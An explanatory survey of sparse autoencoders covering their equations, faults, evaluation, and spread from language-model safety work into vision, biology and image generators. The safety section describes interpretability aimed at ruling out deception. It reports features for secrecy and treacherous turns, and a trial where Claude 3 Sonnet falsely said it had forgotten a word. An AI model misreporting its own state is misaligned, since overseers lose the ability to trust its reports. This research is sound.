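# The spread of sparse autoencoders from AI safety research into vision, biology, medicine and other fields

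## How sparse autoencoders work and why safety researchers built them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active features, many of which people can name. AI safety researchers adapted the method to language models in 2023 and 2024, hoping to see what a model represents internally as well as what it writes. Researchers in other fields have since trained SAEs on models of images, proteins, genomes, medical scans, shopping behaviour and fluid flow. From March 2025, some safety teams came to expect less of the method. Its spread may mean that it has found its proper uses, or that the 
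original research effort has lost its purpose.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in the early experiments, each activation has 512 numbers. An image model holds a similar vector for each patch of a picture, and a protein model holds one for each amino acid. A sparse autoencoder takes in only these vectors, so in principle it can work on any of these models.

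An activation can be read one number at a time, and in some layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron. A unit, such as a neuron, is monosemantic if it responds to only one recognisable concept. Some neurons are monosemantic, but they seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older image model, Inception v1, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these, which respond to several different concepts, are called polysemantic.

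The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the activation, and the model represents a concept by adding some amount of its pattern. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number it can hold at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of others, which researchers call interference. Interference is a small problem if each concept is rare, because overlapping concepts then seldom appear together.

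Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in a small network. They trained it to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

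That result shows that superposition can happen, and it fits what people see in real networks, but it does not prove that large language models work this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, yet the neurons stayed polysemantic. This happens because training favours a neuron that marks several concepts when that lowers the prediction loss. In a simple example, a network has one on-off neuron and four equally likely concepts, only one of which occurs at a time, and each concept calls for a different next word. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron marks one concept, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it marks two. Redesigning the model would therefore not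 have made its neurons readable, so the group turned to taking apart the activations of an ordinary model after training.

### The equations and a small example

Let x be an activation. An encoder turns it into a longer vector z, with one number for each feature, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b

W_e and W_d are matrices that the network learns, b and b_e are offsets that it also learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space. A feature is one entry of z together with its column, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. The second equation therefore rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Training lowers this quantity over a great many activations:

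loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second is the L1 norm of z, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, weighted by the constant λ. The aim is to keep the number of non-zero entries low, but that number generally doesn't change when an entry changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers therefore penalize the L1 norm instead. They also usually fix each column of W_d at length one. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without setting any entries to zero. Training uses no labels.

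An example with two-number activations shows both the trick and its drawback. The dictionary has three directions of length one, d1, d2 and d3, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder (tied weights), as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Both offsets are zero, so each entry of z is the dot product of x with one direction, or zero if that product is negative. Any two different directions in this dictionary have a dot product of −0.5.

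Suppose only the first concept is present, at strength 2, so that x = 2·d1. The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds x exactly even though the three concepts share two dimensions.

If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the activation is x = d1 + d2. The first concept contributes 1 to the dot product with d1 and the second contributes −0.5, leaving 0.5. The dot product with d2 is also 0.5, for the same reason. Because of this interference between concepts, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the true strengths are (1, 1, 0). The network picks the right features but halves their strengths, so the rebuilt activation is half as long as the original and the squared error is 0.25. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and no encoder could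 distinguish the activation from one with no concepts present.

Classic dictionary learning is slower, since it searches separately for the best code for each input, but it can handle d1 + d2 correctly. A search for the sparsest code without negative entries would return (1, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it scales to very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activations). They also worried that a search might be too strong and recover information from an activation that the model itself cannot access. An encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU is much like the model's own layers, so the model can probably access the information that the encoder recovers.

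### Variants and known faults

As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes the autoencoder understate the strength of active features. In the example, encoding the input 2·d1 with a single active feature of strength z gives a loss of (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2 rather than at the true value of 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and they developed several newer designs largely to avoid it.

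TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input, setting the rest to zero. The user chooses k directly, commonly between 32 and 150. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can have more active features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

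A threshold can remove false readings without weakening the true one. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31, so a concept at strength 1 also produces two false readings of 0.31. An encoder offset of −0.31 would remove them but reduce the true reading to 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 removes them and leaves the true reading at 1.

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which arises as a dictionary grows. A broad feature tends to split into narrower ones, and sometimes a narrow feature activates in place of the broad one. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a feature for that word has absorbed it. Anyone using the broad feature as a detector would get unexplained misses. The Matryoshka design, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries of increasing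 size at once, each containing the one before. The smallest has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which pushes it towards broad features, while the larger dictionaries add detail.

Two other faults matter for any field that borrows the method. Many features can end up dead, meaning they never or almost never activate. Also, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce substantially different dictionaries. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur, though frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. A striking feature found in a single run may therefore be an accident of that run. The most common measure of quality, explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces), does not detect this problem, because two different dictionaries can score equally well.

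### Naming and testing features

Training does not label the directions it produces. The simplest way to name one is to collect the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and look for what they share. When there are thousands or millions of features, people use a language model to do this. It reads some of the top examples and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other text. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

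Cunningham and colleagues reported scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. A third, which the language model described as actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so a fluent label can be useless. In the early layers, their features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. Independent component analysis had caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer their features had little advantage left.

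Features can also be matched to annotations, which are labels that exist independently of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which a computer can recognise from its character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. The group said they had picked features that were easy to check, but even for this one, looking only at the top examples would make the feature seem more specific to Arabic script than it is.

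None of this proves that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder could be finding regularities in the text that only leave a trace in the activations. To test this, researchers change the feature while the model is running. In ablation, they remove a feature and check which predictions get worse. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that responds to apostrophes, and the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as one would expect from words like "let's". In steering, they raise or suppress a feature and observe how the output changes. The autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output, so an effect that matches the feature's name is independent evidence for the name.

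Researchers can also check whether a simpler method would have done as well. The usual comparison is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of one concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built rough probes from the same few examples that had led them to particular features. They could not interpret any of the probe directions, and most of the directions failed to steer the model. This was a weak test because probes normally get far more data, and the researchers said their result applied only to cases with very few examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse in later comparisons on language models. Another check is to use random controls, which repeat an analysis with random directions or on an untrained model. The most thorough of these date from 2025 and 2026.

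### From natural images to Claude 3 Sonnet

The mathematics is much older than the safety work. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary, a set of elements from which a few at a time could rebuild patches of natural photographs. The elements they found resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Signal-processing engineers were working on the same problem, and in 2006 Michal Aharon and colleagues published K-SVD, which became a standard algorithm for it. K-SVD alternates between finding sparse codes for the data and improving the dictionary.

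Autoencoders with a sparsity rule followed around 2011. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, notes that the early ones were trained directly on images and learned features such as edges. A 2013 version, the ancestor of TopK, kept only the k strongest units. In 2017, a method called SPINE applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors to try to make them readable. These vectors were the fixed lists of numbers that language software then used to represent words. So sparse autoencoders had already moved once from raw data to a network's own representations, without any connection to AI safety.

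Two papers in autumn 2023 applied the idea to modern language models. Cunningham and colleagues, from EleutherAI, Apollo Research and other groups, studied the Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, though their largest dictionary had 131,072. Nobody yet knew whether the method would work on a large commercial model.

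In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, leaving some 12 million in use.

The features were often abstract. One responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced it on while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. Another feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum,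 the model described itself as the bridge. Larger dictionaries gave finer detail. A single feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became eleven in the largest.

### What safety researchers hoped to find

Elhage and colleagues explained in their 2022 paper on toy models that they wanted to identify a model's features so that they could say it will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing its behaviour cannot establish this, because a test covers only the situations that somebody thought of. A complete list of features might make it possible, because researchers could go through every feature and start to argue that the model has no machinery for deception. They might also catch "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

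A sparse autoencoder differs most from a probe in that researchers don't have to choose in advance which concepts to look for. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish between starting from a concept and looking for it in the network, and starting from the network's parts and asking what they do. A probe takes the first approach, so it can only find concepts its maker has named. Templeton and colleagues describe a model that had learned the board game Othello. Researchers first looked inside it for black and white pieces, but the model tracked which pieces belonged to the player about to move.

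The Claude study gave some support to this hope. Templeton and colleagues found features for secrecy, treacherous turns and biding one's time. In one trial they asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A feature for inner conflict was active just before that reply, and when the researchers increased its activation, the model said that it still knew the word. Nobody had predicted that this feature would matter. But the researchers cautioned that although these features were plausibly useful for safety, they had not shown that any of them was. A feature for betrayal, for example, does not show that a model will betray anyone, because a model trained on a lot of fiction will have one anyway.

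A harder problem is that the dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A safety argument that relies on a complete list of features fails if the missing ones might include the dangerous ones.

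Scientific discovery doesn't require as complete a dictionary of features as safety work does. A biologist whose dictionary misses 40% of what a model has learned can still find something new in the rest and check it in a laboratory. Safety researchers had this use in mind early on. Elhage and colleagues avoided defining a feature as something people can already understand, because AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might have learned chemistry that nobody yet recognises. Sharkey and colleagues ask what people could learn about protein folding or disease from models that outperform human experts.

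## Image recognition models take up the method, 2024 onward

Image models were an easy next step because many of them, like language models, are now transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches, which take the place of text tokens. It often also has a CLS token, a vector that summarises the whole image. The sparse autoencoder's equations stay the same, but people have to interpret and name the features differently.

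### Heat maps and names

An autoencoder trained on patch activations gives each feature a strength at every patch, so researchers can draw the feature as a heat map over the picture. An autoencoder trained on the summary vector gives each feature one strength for the whole picture, without showing where the feature appears. Results from the two kinds of autoencoder are not directly comparable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that most vision studies have worked with whole pictures.

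A tool called CLIP-Dissect made features easier to name, because nobody has to look at the pictures that activate them. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP maps both into one shared space, so it can measure how well a word fits a picture. CLIP-Dissect gives each feature the word from a list that best fits the pictures that activate it. Every feature gets a name this way, even if nothing on the list fits.

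To use the describe-and-predict test from language models on images, researchers must first turn image patches into text. Chiaburu and colleagues divided each picture into a 4 × 4 grid, had a captioning model describe each square, and ran the rest of the test on the captions.

Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to image recognition models in 2024. In April, Hugo Fry published work on sparse autoencoders for vision transformers. In September, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied the method to the older image model with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers already knew that some neurons in the model's early layers respond to curves at particular orientations, and the autoencoder found more curve detectors that filled gaps in the set. The same year, Sukrut Rao and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CLIP, named its features and fed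 them to a linear classifier, so that people could trace a classification back to named concepts. In December, Hyesu Lim and colleagues used image patches to study how adapting a model to a new task changes its visual concepts.

### A score for single features

This early work had no standard way to measure whether one feature kept to one concept. Mateusz Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the monosemanticity score, which measures how much the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another. It is a weighted average over all pairs of different pictures n and m:

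MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is the feature's strength on picture n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of pictures n and m according to a separate image model, DINOv2. Suppose a feature responds at strength 1 to two pictures of koalas and at 0.1 to a picture of a hockey match. The koala pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the hockey picture. The score is then 0.92/1.2, or about 0.77. If the feature also responded to the hockey picture at strength 1, the score would fall to about 0.37.

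The group compared the score with people's judgments. Each question showed the top 16 pictures for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, little better than chance, when the units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

In CLIP itself, the best neuron in each layer scored only 0.01. The best feature in a dictionary of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and design, and the best in a dictionary 64 times as wide scored 1.00. Larger dictionaries have more chances to produce one perfect feature, so comparing whole dictionaries is more convincing than comparing top scores. At equal width, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons, so the improvement does not come only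 from having more units. The drawback is that the autoencoder, with 20 active features, explained only 66.8% of the variance.

Pach and colleagues also steered LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images. They gave it a blank white picture, asked for a short love poem and raised a feature for pencils. As they raised it further, the poem took on attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. For each of the first 1,000 features, they compared LLaVA's one-word description of the blank picture with the pictures that activate that feature. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259, an increase of about half the gap between random pairs of picture and word (0.185) and correct pairs (0.283).

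### Testing features by editing them

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, treated each feature's name as a hypothesis to test by experiment. They encode a patch activation x as strengths f, change some of those strengths to f′, decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct:

x′ = (x − x̂) + x̂′ = x + W_d(f′ − f)

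They add the error back so that the edit moves the activation only along the directions of the changed features, as the second form shows. A poor reconstruction therefore cannot by itself alter the model's answer.

In one test, a classifier using CLIP's activations labeled a photograph as a blue jay. The researchers selected the wing, found a feature for blue feathers and suppressed it. The label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In another test, they suppressed a sand feature in DINOv2 across a beach scene. A simple classifier that labels each patch then labeled the sand "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels of other patches barely changed. These tests are stronger evidence than a gallery of the images that most activate a feature. But the group found its features by manual exploration and reported only qualitative results, which don't show how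 often such edits fail.

Stevens and colleagues also compared what CLIP and DINOv2 had learned. CLIP had a feature for Brazil that responded to the flag, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu. Another CLIP feature responded to crashes in both photographs and cartoons. The closest DINOv2 feature to the Brazil one responded most strongly to lamps. The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. This is a reasonable guess, but a feature absent from one dictionary may still appear in another trained on the same model.

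Thomas Fel and colleagues addressed that instability in February 2025 with the Archetypal SAE. An ordinary autoencoder can place its directions anywhere in activation space, but the archetypal version requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Every run must therefore build its dictionary from the same region of the space, which limits how much the dictionaries can differ. To test whether the features were correct, the group made collages of distinct objects and checked that each kind of object had a feature that responded when it was present. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) that such scenes are too simple to test large dictionaries.

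Another paper from the same month, by Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues, introduced universal sparse autoencoders, which use one set of features for several vision models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the code computed from one model's activations must be able to reconstruct the other models' activations for the same image. This favours features that several models share over those specific to one model.

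### Fish, butterflies and insects

Biologists have large collections of photographs and too few people to describe them. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) asked whether a sparse autoencoder's features could reveal traits that nobody had specified. No existing labels can confirm a new trait, so they tested whether the method would rediscover known ones.

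They began with ordinary scenes, which they used for the main comparison so far between sparse autoencoders and older ways of extracting concepts without labels. The older methods were k-means, which sorts activations into clusters; principal component analysis (PCA); and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF), which builds activations from parts that can only be added. The group fitted all the methods to activations from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, using one set of pictures, and then looked for features that matched the labelled objects in another set. They counted an object as found if its best feature reached an average precision of 0.3. Average precision is high when the patches showing the object come first in a ranking by the feature's strength.

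| Method | Active units per patch | Mean average precision | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| SAE with ReLU | 379 | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 64 | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The autoencoders' lead is large, but the comparison is not quite even. For each object, there were 16,384 autoencoder features to choose from and at most 1,024 PCA components. The number of candidates cannot explain the whole lead, since k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst. The k-means clusters were slightly purer than the ReLU features when judged only on their top 16 patches, but they covered few objects well.

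The choice of image model mattered as much as the choice of method. Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, reached a mean average precision of only 0.110 with the same kind of autoencoder. Captions may help a model learn broad concepts such as Brazil without helping it identify which image patches contain a chair.

The group then trained on 56,300 fish photographs. Features matched seven of ten annotated body parts at the 0.3 threshold, and they matched common parts better than rare ones. This is a problem for discovering new traits, because overlooked traits may well be rare.

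The last test used *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved nearly identical wings. For each feature, the researchers recorded its highest strength anywhere in each photograph. They then compared every possible pair of butterflies from a subspecies and its mimic, calculated how often the first scored higher, and rescaled the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. A co-author with expertise in the wing patterns examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three mimic pairs. The top feature was always a known diagnostic trait, such as the hindwing fringe or the position of a red patch, and three to five of the features in each set were known traits. One photograph that seemed out of place had the wrong species label. Beattie and colleagues do not claim any new trait and leave that search to future work.

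In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond more often in one insect species than in its genus as a whole. They drew boxes around the image patches where those features were active and had a vision-language model describe what was in the boxes. This produced 80,000 trait descriptions for 19,000 photographs. Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. Descriptions made with the boxes averaged 3.91, while those made from the photographs alone averaged 3.15. The group also tried Grad-CAM, an older technique that highlights the regions behind a classification, and found its highlights too diffuse, though it illustrated this with an example rather than a score.

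The descriptions were less useful as training data. BioCLIP, a model for recognising organisms, correctly identified 34.8% of the insects in an outside test before further training and 39.9% after training on the descriptions. Training on the same photographs with only species names gave 39.6%, so nearly all the gain came from the photographs and their labels. The descriptions may still help ecologists who want the traits themselves.

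### Checking features against human labels

Most of these studies used their own measures of success. Klotz and colleagues started from existing human labels, including 312 attributes of birds such as belly pattern and wing colour. For each attribute, they searched for the feature that was active on the pictures with that label. Because dictionaries often split a concept across features, they also built groups of up to three. They picked the best feature, set aside the pictures it accounted for, and then picked the next. A group counted as active if any of its features was active.

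A feature could still match a label only because two things tend to occur together, such as a belly pattern and a kind of background. So the group used an image generator to make pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast. When the breast changes from plain to spotted, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. With one common design, TopK, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits, which suggests that some of the extra matches were coincidences. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They tried sizes from 128 to 4,096 features, far smaller than many in use.

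Linear probes trained on the bird labels matched them clearly better than any dictionary did. Some gap is expected, since only the probes are supervised. The gap means that the activations contain more information about these attributes than the features recover, and that a probe is probably the better choice for someone who already has labels for a trait.

The same study found that the monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from an untrained one or from random numbers, which casts doubt on its use for grading a whole dictionary. The score may still help in comparing trained dictionaries. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) added a penalty to TopK that suppresses features just outside the top k. On a vision transformer with k = 32, this raised the average score from 0.346 to 0.474. The share of a typical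 feature's pictures that came from its most common class, a measure based on labels rather than similarity, also rose from 24% to 38%.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared several measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. The autoencoders explained at least 89% of the variance, yet their average describe-and-predict scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The monosemanticity score did not track the describe-and-predict score, and neither correlated strongly with sparsity, reconstruction or how close the dictionary was to the data. Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. Captions lose visual detail, and the check against human judgement involved 16 people and two features.

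The monosemanticity scores in that study were also very low, at most 0.11, which the researchers link to training on patches. The scores may also be low because of the formula printed by Pach and colleagues, which divides by the number of picture pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature active on 2% of pictures could never score above 0.0004. Pach and colleagues' own scores run up to 1, which only makes sense if they divided by the total weight.

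A feature with a good name may still be useless for steering. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored all 65,536 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP for interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score measured how well the best word from a list of 1,197 fitted the feature. To score steerability, they artificially activated the feature while LLaVA processed a blank image, then compared the model's one-word answer with the feature's name. About 36% of features were below average on both scores, and 19% were above average on both.

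The 19% is the share of features that scored above average on both interpretability and steering. It doesn't measure how many features work, because many features would score below average even in a dictionary where all were excellent. The weak relationship between the two scores is more informative. About 39% of features were above average for interpretability and 44% for steering. If the scores were unrelated, 17% would be above average on both, which is close to the 19% the group found. Choosing features for their interpretability is therefore a poor way to find ones that steer well.

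Kulkarni and colleagues also counted how many concepts from various lists appeared as the name of at least one feature. Coverage was 96% for the list of 1,197 visual concepts, but 73% and 55% for two longer lists related to the training pictures. To address this, they delete the weakest features and add new ones trained to match concepts the user supplies. This improved interpretability by 32% and steering by 14.5% on average. However, users must again say in advance what to look for, at least for the added features.

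### Concepts that are not single directions

A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, but some concepts may need more than one. Hues, for example, form a circle, as do the days of the week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved structures like these in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

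A sparse autoencoder could in principle represent a circle with very few features, because the three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the earlier example can rebuild any point in their plane from non-negative strengths. Trained autoencoders of five designs instead spread each curve over many partly redundant features, most of which covered a short stretch of it. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active for one year in every ten.

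Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain why different training runs produce different features, since two runs can divide the same curve at different points. In their view, it could also explain why steering with one feature is unreliable, since doing so pushes the activation off the curve. Their tests used a language model and synthetic data. This plausibly happens in image models too, where the curve detectors of InceptionV1 divide a circle of orientations among themselves.

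Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out when features can isolate a concept. A feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary fits between the concept's examples and all others. A group of features that must all be active marks out a region with no dents or holes. On a disc of colours with grey in the middle and vivid hues around the rim, one feature can isolate red, but isolating grey takes a group because the hues surround it. No such group can isolate all the vivid colours, since any region with no dents or holes that contains the whole rim also contains grey. The teams of features that Klotz and colleagues built could isolate them, because a team needs only one active member.

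The butterfly method ranks features one at a time, so it could miss a trait of this kind. If the width of a wing band varies continuously, several features might each cover part of the range, and none of them would separate the two subspecies well.

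## Image generators, from October 2024

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from random noise and runs the same network many times, often 50, removing some of the noise at each step. A written prompt guides every step through cross-attention layers, where each position in the image draws information from the words. The Stable Diffusion models in most of these studies use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid in its "down" blocks, passes it through a bottleneck and enlarges it again in its "up" blocks.

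Unlike a language model, a diffusion model computes a new activation for the same image position at every step. The first steps work from almost pure noise and the last from a nearly finished picture, so a dictionary trained on one step may not fit another. Researchers can train a separate dictionary for each step, but then nothing links a feature in one dictionary to a feature in the next, which makes it hard to follow a concept as the picture forms.

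### Switching features on in SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, began with SDXL Turbo, which is a compressed version of the slower generator SDXL and needs only one to four steps to produce an image. They collected activations in one-step mode, so they had only one time step to consider.

They trained their autoencoders on the updates made by transformer blocks. A block takes the activation at each position, computes a change and adds it to the activation. Training on the change alone separates the block's contribution from those of earlier blocks. Of the 11 blocks with cross-attention, the group chose the four with the most effect on the picture. They ran 1.5 million captions through the model, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best dictionaries had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each position.

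To switch a feature on, they add its direction f to the update Δ at chosen positions:

Δ′ = Δ + A·f

The user sets the strength A separately for each position, and a negative A turns the feature down. Everything else stays the same, as in the edits by Stevens and colleagues. The group built an app that lets a user paint a region of the picture and apply a feature there.

The same dictionaries worked in four-step Turbo and in the SDXL base model, which ran for 20 steps. Turbo's origin in SDXL probably helped. Explained variance stayed high throughout, and after the first few steps the active features changed little from one step to the next. SDXL needed one adjustment because at each step it runs once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference between the results. A feature added to both runs partly cancels out, so the group added it to the run with the prompt and subtracted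 it from the run without. The group also trained a new autoencoder for Flux-schnell, a generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, and showed examples of edited pictures.

In hands-on use, one "down" block seemed to set the composition, the first of two "up" blocks to add details, and the second to fill in colour, texture and style. The role of the bottleneck block remained unclear.

To measure such effects, the group built a benchmark from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". The image generator makes both pictures from the same starting noise. A segmentation model outlines the pig and the bunny, and the researchers rank the features inside the outlines by how much more active they are in the pig picture than in the bunny picture. They then transfer the top features from the pig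 picture while the generator is making the bunny picture. A good edit brings the result closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, while changing the bunny picture as little as possible.

The benchmark has 296 pairs in nine categories of edit. For a given amount of change to the picture, editing features matched the new prompt more closely than editing individual neurons in every category except deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere instead. Feature edits also beat a simpler method that transfers the whole update inside the outline without a dictionary. But the researchers call that method highly effective, and feature edits approached its results as they transferred more features. The dictionary's advantage was therefore finer control over how much to transfer.

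The benchmark confirmed only part of the division of labour between the blocks. It mostly selected features from the second "up" block for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from the first "up" block for other edits. It rarely selected features from the supposed composition block, possibly because the two pictures in a pair share their noise and most of their prompt, so they tend to have similar layouts already. The evidence for the claim about composition still comes from the group's use of the app.

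### How early the picture takes shape

Two other studies trained separate autoencoders for different time steps. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) passed labelled photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. For each feature, they calculated the standard deviation of the class labels of the ten pictures that activated it most. A low value is meant to show that the feature is specific to one class. For photographs of pets, the lowest value came from a middle "up" layer near the end of denoising. For Caltech-101, a collection of more varied objects, it came from the bottleneck at a noisier step. The researchers suggest that coarse shapes are enough to tell elephants from ships, while telling dog breeds apart requires detail.

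The measure is poor because class numbers are arbitrary. Nine pictures of one breed and one of another score about 0.3 if the two breeds have neighbouring numbers, and about 11 if they are first and last in a list of 37. Ten random pets would score about 10, and the four layers scored between 8.59 and 9.90. Ordinary classifiers support the result on pets better, identifying the breed 88.6% of the time from the middle "up" layer and 70.0% from the bottleneck. The group also examined a diffusion transformer, where features in the middle block kept most closely to single breeds, but did not find the features for similar poses and camera framing that it had seen in the U-Net.

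In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied how early in generation a picture's layout can be predicted from the features. They trained autoencoders on the first, middle and last of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 steps. To name the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts, used other vision models to outline and label the objects, and gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object. For new prompts, they used the active features at each position to predict where each named object would appear.

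A prediction's score was the area it shared with the real object, divided by the total area the two covered. The average score was about 0.26 even in the first step, when the model's own estimate of the final picture shows nothing recognisable. Two shapes of equal size get this score if they share about 41% of their area. The predictions at this step therefore gave a rough layout, and guessing the centre of the picture every time would also score above zero. The predictions had nearly stopped improving by the middle step.

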